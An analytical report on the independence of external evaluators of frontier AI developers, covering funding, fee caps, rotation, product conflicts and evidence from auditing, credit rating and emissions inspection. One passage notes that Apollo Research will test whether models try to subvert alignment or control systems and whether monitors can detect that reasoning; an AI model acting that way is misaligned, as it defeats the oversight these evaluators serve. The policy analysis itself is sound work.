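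The sums could be large enough to matter. A donor who owns $1 billion of shares in a developer might give $10 million to an evaluator. If a harsh report then cut the share price by 1%, the donor would lose as much as they gave. The evaluator's managers could realise this even if the donor never complained.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If so, the standard doesn't answer the original objection.

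Bak-Coleman had expected a different defence, that some of the billionaires have already moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That defence has some force, because people can't get richer from shares they have given away. But a charity that holds the shares has more to give away when they rise, and evaluators are among the possible recipients. Bak-Coleman answers that the problem lies in the structure and in how the public sees it, whatever any individual intends.

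At least some of these donors plausibly pay for evaluations because they are worried about AI, and they might welcome an alarming report even if it cost them money. That would make the evaluators less likely to flatter developers but not independent, since a donor's fears can bias a finding just as their shares can. A better reply to Bak-Coleman's argument is METR's published criticism of Anthropic, which shows that the funding hasn't kept METR quiet. The argument doesn't depend on any donor having changed a finding, so it mainly challenges independence in appearance.

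A ban on donors with any stake in AI would go too far. As Brundage and colleagues point out in discussing auditors' own investments, many frontier AI companies are in public stock indices, so people can own part of them through an ordinary fund. Most foundations with an endowment probably do. A more practical rule would require evaluators to name every donor that supplies more than, say, 10% of their income, and require those donors to disclose any large direct holding in a developer. Pooled charitable funds would have to provide the same information about their own large contributors, or donors could avoid the rule by giving through them.

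For-profit evaluators have investors instead of donors, and in such a small industry an investor may compete with the company under evaluation. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic had invested in, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. He also notes that the standard bars financial control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it does, Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly or take too much interest in what it learns there.

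### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose to pay for evaluation directly and disclosed that it was doing so. Under the arrangement it announced in September 2026, Accenture's evaluators would observe models during training and speak directly to employees. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, and could report incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

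Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay for the work, although the announcement called for pooled or government funding instead. Anthropic went ahead because neither existed yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion or more in building capacity, but that money isn't a fee, and outsiders can't work out from it what Anthropic will pay Accenture for an evaluation.

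Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, including a practice built around Claude, Anthropic's family of models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and the deal made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. By September 2026, Accenture had become the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc.

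Being a big customer probably strengthens Accenture's position, since Anthropic would not want to lose it. The consulting work is more worrying because Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. If Faculty reported a serious flaw in the model, it would cast doubt on a product its parent company helps to sell, and it might contradict advice Accenture had already given its clients. A fee cap would not address this conflict, because the money comes from those clients and not from Anthropic.

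Accenture might be able to move some clients to another developer's models, since it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but a finding that frightened businesses away from advanced AI in general would still hurt it.

It is debatable whether Accenture meets the criteria that Anthropic published a month later, which exclude evaluators that depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. But if tens of thousands of its programmers come to rely on Claude Code every day, that could amount to operational dependence. Anthropic itself applies the criteria.

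Anthropic's disclosure of the payment is useful because readers can take it into account. In financial auditing, though, disclosure is useful partly because somebody can act on it. An ethics standard published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) provides for fee disclosure both to the people who govern a public-interest client and to outside stakeholders. The people who govern the client can look for another auditor, and shareholders can press them to do so. Readers who distrust Faculty's report on Anthropic have no vote on the choice of evaluator, and they would have few replacements to suggest.

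More detailed disclosure would still help. Anthropic and Accenture could publish the annual fee, its share of Faculty's income and the grounds on which either side may end the contract. Contract terms could do more than disclosure. If Anthropic had to pay for five years whatever Faculty reported, it couldn't use the fee as a threat until renewal came near. Brundage and colleagues agree that payment must not depend on results, but warn that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still think future work depends on favourable findings.

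### Pooled funds and levies

In a pooled fund, developers, governments or donors contribute money and the fund's managers decide which evaluators to pay, so developers don't pay their evaluators directly. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, used a central fund but also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, so the fund's effect can't be separated from the effect of that change.

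Koivula and Tlaie offer the most concrete proposal for AI. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, comparable to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would set eligibility criteria, then select and pay the assessors itself.

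The amounts seem sufficient. If four developers spent $100 billion, $80 billion, $40 billion and $19 billion (hypothetical figures, but within the range Koivula and Tlaie used), the fund would collect about $120 million a year. But capital spending is a doubtful basis for the charge. A developer that rents most of its computing power from cloud companies has little capital spending, so it could pay very little while training some of the most capable models. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis, though somewhat harder to verify.

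A contributor's withdrawal is a bigger problem. In this example, the largest contributor provides about 42% of the money. Even with equal contributions, pooling doesn't reduce what an evaluator can lose. An evaluator with four equal clients loses 25% of its income when one cancels. If the same four developers instead paid equally into a fund for five evaluators and one left, the fund would have to cut its spending by 25%, which would cost each evaluator 25% of its funding if spread evenly.

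Pooling makes the threat harder to carry out because a developer could no longer punish one evaluator alone. It would have to leave the whole fund, which would attract attention and annoy the other members. In the earlier model, this lowers p, the chance that a harsh report leads to retaliation.

But the developer could put pressure on the fund's managers instead. Suppose it tells them it is unhappy with one evaluator and is reconsidering its membership. The managers can keep giving that evaluator the same amount of work and risk losing a quarter of everybody's budget, or they can quietly give it less work next year. Reducing one evaluator's work to protect four others could look like the responsible choice, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

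Reserves would make it easier for a fund to resist pressure from a contributor. A fund that had saved two years' worth of spending could cover the loss of a quarter of its income for eight years. Members could also promise money several years ahead, or agree to keep paying for a long notice period after they leave. Written rules for dividing the money would leave managers less room to favour a contributor. These measures all require developers to give up power voluntarily when the fund's founders most need their money.

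A compulsory levy avoids that problem, because a developer can't stop paying without breaking the law. Developers could still lobby legislators to reduce the levy, and would find it easy to organise because there are so few of them. But changing a law is slower and more public than calling a fund manager.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an intermediate arrangement in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by an industry fee that developers opt into. Government oversight would make it harder for a developer to pressure the clearinghouse's managers. The opt-in fee is the weak part, because a developer could presumably leave unless membership brought something it couldn't do without, such as access to government contracts.

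Governments could also pay evaluators from general taxation. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and adversarial testing. Commenters had warned the agency that companies can capture the auditors they hire. Tax funding would remove developers' power to withdraw payment, but would give some of that power to whoever controls the budget.

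In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list several parties that could pay for an audit instead of the company being audited. Insurers appeal to them because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, and so wants an accurate audit. This incentive is weaker for the worst risks, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. It has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost ten times that limit or a thousand times. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can easily handle global, systemic risks, and think strong liability laws would have to come first.

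Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work could also pay. There are thousands of them, so an evaluator they funded could easily meet a 10% cap. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, and most would probably care more about whether a model makes mistakes in their own work than about whether it could help somebody build a weapon. A small compulsory charge on large AI contracts could deal with the free riding, though it would amount to another levy.

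Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these payment models because they found little evidence on how well the models work. They called for urgent research and for progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, instead requires large developers to hire their own auditors, and Anthropic also pays Accenture directly under their September arrangement.

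## Do rotation, cooling-off periods and bans on side business use up the few qualified evaluators?

Rotation, cooling-off periods and bans on side business make certain people or organisations ineligible for a job, whereas payment rules change where an evaluator's money comes from. A small company that loses its accountant this way can easily find another, but a frontier developer may run out of qualified evaluators. It could then have to choose between an evaluator with a conflict of interest and no outside evaluator.

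### How fast the supply runs out

Suppose, for illustration, that conflict rules have a 0.6 probability of disqualifying each organisation that is good enough to evaluate a developer, independently of the others. With five such organisations, the chance that none remains is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With three, it is 0.6³, or about 22%.

A developer with five candidates will therefore usually find one evaluator, but it may need more than one. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks each frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks. If a developer needs two evaluators, five candidates will be too few about 34% of the time.

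| Candidates | Chance that none remains | Chance that fewer than two remain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 8% | 34% |
| 8 | 2% | 11% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% |

The table covers a single developer. If five developers draw on the same five candidates, and an evaluator's conflicts with one developer are unrelated to its conflicts with the others, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one developer has no eligible evaluator.

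The calculation also assumes that evaluators' conflicts are unrelated to one another, which is clearly wrong in this field. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across the Forum's twelve members. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose funds support METR.

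Many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of AI safety work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement. If a regulator disqualified evaluators for those ties, it could lose most of the specialist nonprofits at once.

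Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared problem, such as a common donor with a large stake in the developer, disqualifies all five candidates. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance of being disqualified for its own reasons. Each candidate's overall chance of disqualification is still 60%, but the chance that none remain rises from 8% to about 23%. The chance that fewer than two remain rises only from 34% to 35%. Shared ties therefore matter mostly because they make it more likely that no candidates are left.

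Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how a shared source of money could have this effect. In 2025, Transluce got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of these donations were unrestricted, and no developer gave money as an organisation. A 15% cap on income from any one developer's staff would bar Transluce from evaluating Anthropic but not OpenAI. It would also bar any other evaluator that relied as heavily on the same donors from evaluating Anthropic.

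Counting organisations probably overstates the supply of evaluators, because an eligible one may be busy. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months working inside OpenAI, which is 24 person-months of skilled work for a pilot at one developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. If that is right, good evaluations will continue to occupy staff for months at a time.

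### What rotation would gain and cost

Rotation encourages candour in the earlier model, where an evaluator benefited from being candid only if its reputation was worth more than 8 times a year's access. If a rule forces the evaluator out next year and it never expects to return, the developer has no future access to withhold, so the threshold falls to zero in the evaluator's final year.

With only a few evaluators, though, an evaluator that leaves a developer will probably return. Suppose it evaluates the developer for three years, stays away for three and is then eligible again. With the same hypothetical numbers as before, the evaluator does better by being candid in the last year of a term if reputation is worth more than about 2.7. In the first year, the threshold is about 4.6. Both are well below 8, so rotation still helps, but the evaluator still has reason to worry about its relationship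 with the developer.

On this schedule, a developer that always needs two evaluators must have four eligible organisations to alternate between. If each of five candidates has a 40% chance of being eligible, four or more will be eligible only about 9% of the time.

Rotation also loses knowledge that the outgoing evaluator has built up. A successor to METR would have to learn much of Anthropic's infrastructure from scratch. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so it can notice when the company's arguments change. A newcomer could read the old reports but wouldn't remember the evidence that Anthropic removed from them.

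Rotating individuals is less demanding than rotating whole organisations. The evaluator could replace its lead reviewer every couple of years and keep the rest of the team, much as accounting firms rotate the partner in charge of an audit. This would help keep reviewers from growing too familiar with the lab, but the organisation would still depend on the lab for access. It also requires enough staff, and Gyges argues that METR already has too few to check Anthropic.

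Gyges also notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. A similar rule needn't disqualify all of METR if it can assign staff without such ties, but the rule becomes harder to follow as more of the staff have them.

METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, so even a three-year rotation limit would not force it out until late 2029. Regulators could write the rule now and decide closer to that date whether there are enough evaluators to apply it.

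### Large audits and medical devices

Financial auditing also has a shortage of top firms. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit nearly all of the largest listed companies in the United States and Britain. There were five such firms until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

A choice of four audit firms can quickly shrink to one or two. An international bank that has to replace its auditor may find that a second firm runs some of the bank's computer systems and can't audit its own work, and that a third lacks specialists in banking in one of the bank's main markets. That leaves only the fourth firm, which knows the bank has no alternative.

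In 2003, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, raised this concern about large companies' limited choice of auditors. In 2008, it concluded that the audit market's concentration did not call for immediate action. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was more worried in 2019 and recommended separating the big firms' audit work from their consulting and bringing smaller firms into large audits.

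The EU requires listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate auditors, but rotation doesn't create more firms that can audit a multinational. A company that has to leave one of the Big Four can hire another. Rotation could increase concentration if companies leaving mid-sized auditors choose bigger ones.

A large company such as a bank can end a consulting contract with an audit firm a year or two before it needs a new auditor, which makes the firm eligible again. AI developers mostly lack this remedy. Planning would remove some of the conflicts in AI too, but an evaluator can't easily resolve conflicts that come from its founders' careers, or replace its donors, that quickly.

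The EU's experience with medical devices is more worrying. Many devices there need a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that national authorities have approved and that is often a private company. After scandals over faulty implants, the EU tightened the requirements for these certifiers and made existing ones apply again, but too few qualified in time to handle the work. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines, which let many devices stay on the market longer with certificates issued under the older, weaker rules.

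Those reforms demanded more expertise and closer supervision as well as more independence, so independence rules alone didn't cause the shortage. But an AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, setting strict requirements, finding that few evaluators meet them, and then having to choose between blocking products and postponing the rule. Delay is easier to justify when patients may suffer from losing a useful device than when a developer may miss a launch date. Even so, a government that wants its companies to stay ahead would be under a lot of pressure to postpone the rule.

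### An excuse for having no evaluator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for a shortage of evaluators. It excuses a developer from the commitment to use qualified independent evaluators if the developer searches for them but fails to appoint any.

Some exemption of this kind is reasonable. Without it, a developer could violate the code simply because every qualified evaluator was busy, and an evaluator that knew it was the only one available could demand almost anything.

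The exemption lets a developer that would rather avoid scrutiny benefit from the shortage of evaluators. The developer can make its search more likely to fail by offering low pay, short notice or narrow access, or by demanding broad rights to redact the report. An evaluator that turns down those terms to protect its independence would help the developer qualify for the exemption.

Developers can also create conflicts through ordinary business decisions. If the rules disqualify an evaluator because a developer has invested in it, hired it as a consultant or recruited its staff, each of those decisions leaves the developer with fewer evaluators to choose from. This can happen without bad faith, for example when a company invests in an evaluator because it admires the work.

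If a developer bought an evaluator, there would be fewer independent evaluators for everyone. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If it had accepted, no other developer could have counted it as independent.

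How often the exemption applies will depend on what "qualified" and "independent" mean. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the European AI Office held on this question. A more demanding definition, which critics of the industry will want, makes it easier for a developer to claim the exemption by showing that no evaluator meets the definition.

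Requiring the developer to publish the terms it offered and its reason for rejecting each candidate could change the incentive. If no candidate met the full standard, the developer would have to use the least conflicted one and disclose the conflicts. The public would then get an imperfect evaluation, which is probably better than none as long as readers know its flaws.

### AEF-1 and its critics

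The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, disqualifies few people because it relies mostly on disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the organisations that follow the standard also had a large part in setting it.

AEF-1 contains one firm prohibition, which is that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts for each evaluation. A checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

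Bak-Coleman objects that this question covers only people's current jobs. Someone who left OpenAI last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone with an offer from Anthropic. He gives three examples:

- One evaluator who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its system card for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
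- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and has a credit for evaluations and infrastructure in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

The job talks seem the most serious of these, because the evaluator had something to gain from Anthropic at the time. To METR's credit, Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment. They were the most useful fact about the evaluator's employment, and METR apparently disclosed them even though the standard didn't require it.

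Bak-Coleman also makes up a case to test the rules on family ties. Andy and his sister start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

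One family is unlikely to have this many conflicts, but each is plausible in a field this small. A broad duty to disclose potential conflicts should arguably cover all of them, but Andy would have to decide for himself what counts. A specific question would make it harder for him to leave out the job offer.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't bar control by a competitor, a gap that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire illustrates. Anthropic's own criteria have a similar gap. Under them, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates, but they don't cover a developer that holds equity in the evaluator.

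Many of these gaps could be closed without losing any evaluators. Bak-Coleman cites the scientific journal PNAS, which requires authors to declare competing interests that arose in the 48 months before they submitted a paper, but still lets them publish. AEF-1 could adopt the same four-year period and also ask about job talks, siblings and parents. Hewitt and Cunningham could still do their work, and readers would know where they had worked before.

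His example from medicine goes a little further. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. This lets the panel use the member's knowledge while limiting their influence over the result.

### Keeping the expert but limiting the role

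Brundage and colleagues had reached a similar compromise in January 2026. Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in frontier companies, often because they used to work there. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest.

They therefore want the strictest rule for lead auditors, who should hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Others on the team could hold shares if they disclosed them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a specific technical task but not lead the audit. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Any departure from normal practice would need a prominent explanation.

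Such rules could greatly increase the supply of eligible evaluators. If they halved each evaluator's chance of being disqualified, from 60% to 30%, the chance that fewer than two of five remained would fall from 34% to about 3%. The halving is a guess, but when there are only five candidates, small changes to who must step aside can matter a lot.

The obvious way to cheat is to appoint a lead auditor with no conflicts who signs whatever a conflicted subcontractor writes. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. They also point out that people could appoint a figurehead even without any such rule. But in a small field, the expert on a narrow task may be the only person on the team who can judge the answer, so calling that person a subcontractor wouldn't reduce their influence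 much.

Asking people to sell their shares would be simpler. Brundage and colleagues noted that former staff often can't sell at short notice because many developers are private. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make selling easier for its former employees once any restrictions on sales expire.

Some evaluators already exclude individual staff who have conflicts of interest. Transluce bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) likewise excludes anyone with a financial interest from the relevant evaluation. Each exclusion takes one person off one project, which removes much less evaluation capacity than disqualifying the whole organisation would.

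Neither policy sets a waiting period for people who have just left a developer. Transluce's funding disclosures have a related gap, because they count donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with very valuable shares and donated a month later wouldn't be included in the 32%.

Cooling-off periods for people who move from evaluators to developers need particular care. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year after a member of the audit team takes one of the company's top finance jobs. If regulators copied this rule for AI, a developer could get rid of an evaluator by hiring its lead reviewer. This is less of a danger in accounting because a listed company must still find another auditor.

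A ban on the reviewer taking the job would avoid that problem but could discourage people from becoming evaluators. Developers are among the main employers in the field, and few researchers would want to rule out working for several of them. It would be better to put the duty on the developer. As a condition of claiming independent evaluation, it could promise not to recruit anyone who had evaluated it in the past year. The evaluating organization would remain eligible, and the reviewer could still work for any other developer.

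Job talks between an evaluator and the developer during an evaluation are easier to deal with. The evaluator should either end the talks or leave the project, which would take one person off the team for a few weeks or months. If the team can't spare that person, it should at least have a colleague without the conflict check their work and say so in the report.

### Evaluators with products to sell

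Side business poses a different problem, because several specialist evaluators also make tools. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. By May it was hiring for monitoring work, and it now offers a monitoring tool called Watcher on its website.

At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the systems meant to keep them aligned or under control. One of its four questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If OpenAI used Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, Apollo would partly be checking its own work. Otherwise, Apollo may benefit from finding that developers' existing monitors are inadequate, since that would help it sell Watcher as an alternative.

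So the product could make Apollo either too lenient or too harsh. Under the conflict rules it published in November 2025, Apollo can't take payment that depends on results, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it asks clients to pay market rates. The rules don't cover conflicts created by the product. An obvious addition would be to bar Apollo from selling Watcher to a developer while it is evaluating that developer, and for about a year afterwards.

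The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed something close to this in an open letter, which says that embedded evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by frontier companies or have other significant commercial business with them. The proposal seems hard to reconcile with Accenture's consulting business built on Claude, but it would still let Apollo sell monitoring tools to a bank or a hospital.

A broader ban on selling products, strictly applied, could exclude three of the four outside assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026, including some of the people best able to examine a model's internal workings. Only METR lacks a product line. Apollo has Watcher, Goodfire has its interpretability platform, and Transluce has Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce's policy also allows it to sell products to developers.

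Goodfire's role is doubtful for another reason. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will use its own platform to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

That seems right, and it suggests that Goodfire can keep improving OpenAI's models as a contractor while OpenAI stops counting that work towards its promise of independent assessment. OpenAI's count of independent evaluators would fall from four to three, but it would lose nothing useful because the same people would still be doing the same work.

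For the others, a total ban on side business would also make fee caps harder to meet. If an evaluator has four developer clients that pay equal fees, and no client may provide more than 15% of its income, it needs at least 40% from elsewhere. Selling monitoring tools to ordinary businesses is one of the few ways a specialist could earn that much without depending on donors. If a regulator banned those sales and enforced the cap, the evaluator would have to get the money from philanthropists or the government, or stop evaluating some of its clients, which would only make it more dependent on the rest.

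## Would more evaluators help, or does it matter more who chooses them?

If conflict rules leave too few evaluators, the obvious remedy is to train and fund more of them. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of frontier AI auditors to grow quickly without losing quality, and suggest an accreditation programme with several grades and specialist endorsements. More evaluators would make it easier to find one without a conflict of interest and to staff assessments that take months.

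But developers mostly choose their own evaluators, so having more evaluators would also give them more choice. A developer that wanted an easy assessment would be more likely to find an evaluator willing to provide one, and the other evaluators would know it. Credit rating and vehicle inspection offer evidence on how inspectors respond to this kind of competition, and much of it is discouraging.

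### When a third agency entered credit rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors read it for free, but the borrower usually pays for it, which gives the agency a reason to please the company it is judging. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, then grew through mergers and its own expansion. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

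Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether ratings from the two older agencies changed most where Fitch's market share had grown most. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share came with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or about one in nine after adjusting for fixed differences between companies and changes in the companies' finances.

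The ratings also became less informative about which companies would default, which suggests that they weren't higher simply because companies were safer. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good ("investment grade") one, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

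Becker and Milbourn doubt that companies caused this by shopping around. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by going elsewhere. They think a more likely cause is that competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation. An agency with less future business at stake has less to lose by being lenient, and DeAngelo's argument about auditors works the same way.

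The result is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some way nobody measured. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and rejected them. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects. The evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

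Competition sometimes helps. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurers improved when S&P began competing with the only established agency, and other research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and analysts' short-term forecasts are soon proved right or wrong. AI evaluators look more like bond raters in both respects. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays it, and a judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe could take years to prove wrong.

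### Shopping for a lenient inspector

"Audit shopping", as accountants call it, is a simpler problem than a weakened reputation. A customer who wants a pass, and won't be harmed if it's wrong, looks for the inspector most likely to give it. The customer doesn't have to bribe or threaten anybody. Inspectors notice that the customers they fail don't come back, and some become more lenient.

New York State lets private garages test whether cars pollute too much. It fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so the garage could lose a lot of repair work.

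Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Pass rates alone can't prove that garages cheated, since cars in areas with more garages might be cleaner. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. These sites did not become more lenient when there were more test sites nearby. The effect of competition was also concentrated in older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate.

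New garages responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones. With no rival nearby, though, new garages passed fewer cars than established ones did, so being new didn't in itself make them lenient. A new AI evaluator may face similar pressure from competitors, because it has no past work to show and badly needs a first well-known client.

The New York study offers little evidence about a market as small as frontier AI, because most of its garages were already in or near a crowded market. Chile is a closer comparison. About half of its local inspection markets outside Santiago have a single firm, and the government decides when another may enter. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) follows 13 markets where the government let in more firms, and compares results for the same cars at the same stations before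 and after a competitor arrived.

The pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars as before. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened, which suggests the existing firms were already trying to keep their customers. Most of the increase came when a market went from one firm to two. Further competitors added much less, which may explain why the effect in New York was so small.

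Barahona and colleagues also found about 20% more fine-particle pollution in markets with a new competitor, although that estimate is imprecise and the increase faded after two years. The result for pass rates is more convincing, but it comes from only 13 markets. The estimated effect on pass rates is also smaller and less precise without adjusting for each station's own long-term trend.

They recommend giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by competitive tender. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do something like this. A sole inspector can be strict without losing business, because drivers must have their cars inspected and can't take them to a competitor. It also has so many customers that no single driver matters much; the median Chilean market has about 40,000 vehicles.

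A sole AI evaluator would have about five possible clients, and some of them could still decline an evaluation. It would therefore depend on each client much more than a Chilean inspector does. But the Chilean evidence suggests that governments should be careful when a developer first gets a choice between two credible evaluators, because that may be when leniency starts to win business.

### More evaluators, but the same five clients

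Governments and donors can create more evaluators, but they can't easily create more frontier developers. If five developers each hire two evaluators and pay the same fee for every contract, there are ten contracts, however many evaluators compete for them.

The table applies the break-even calculation from the discussion of fee caps. It assumes that evaluators have no other income and would certainly lose the client if they reported honestly.

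| Evaluators | Contracts each | Share of income from one client | Chance of discovery needed to deter a cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | no chance is high enough |

With ten evaluators instead of two, each would have a single client and no other business to protect. Real evaluators would have other reasons to be honest, such as conscience, donors and the hope of future work. Still, a government that paid for ten new specialist firms could end up making all of them weaker. It would do better to attract organisations that already have customers outside frontier AI.

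More evaluators would also help if several examined the same evidence. Each would then know that another could contradict it, which would raise the chance of exposure in the earlier model of candour. A developer that hires different evaluators for different questions doesn't create this check. For example, Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is unlikely to reveal whether Goodfire was too generous on a different question.

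Even having several evaluators assess the same model doesn't guarantee honest results. Moody's and S&P rated almost all the same corporate bonds, so investors could compare their ratings, but Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of those ratings fell as Fitch, a competitor, grew. A second evaluator is therefore most useful when the developer can't use it to replace the first.

### The Gujarat experiment

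The best evidence on who should choose an inspector comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator.

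This system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably did not take all the readings.

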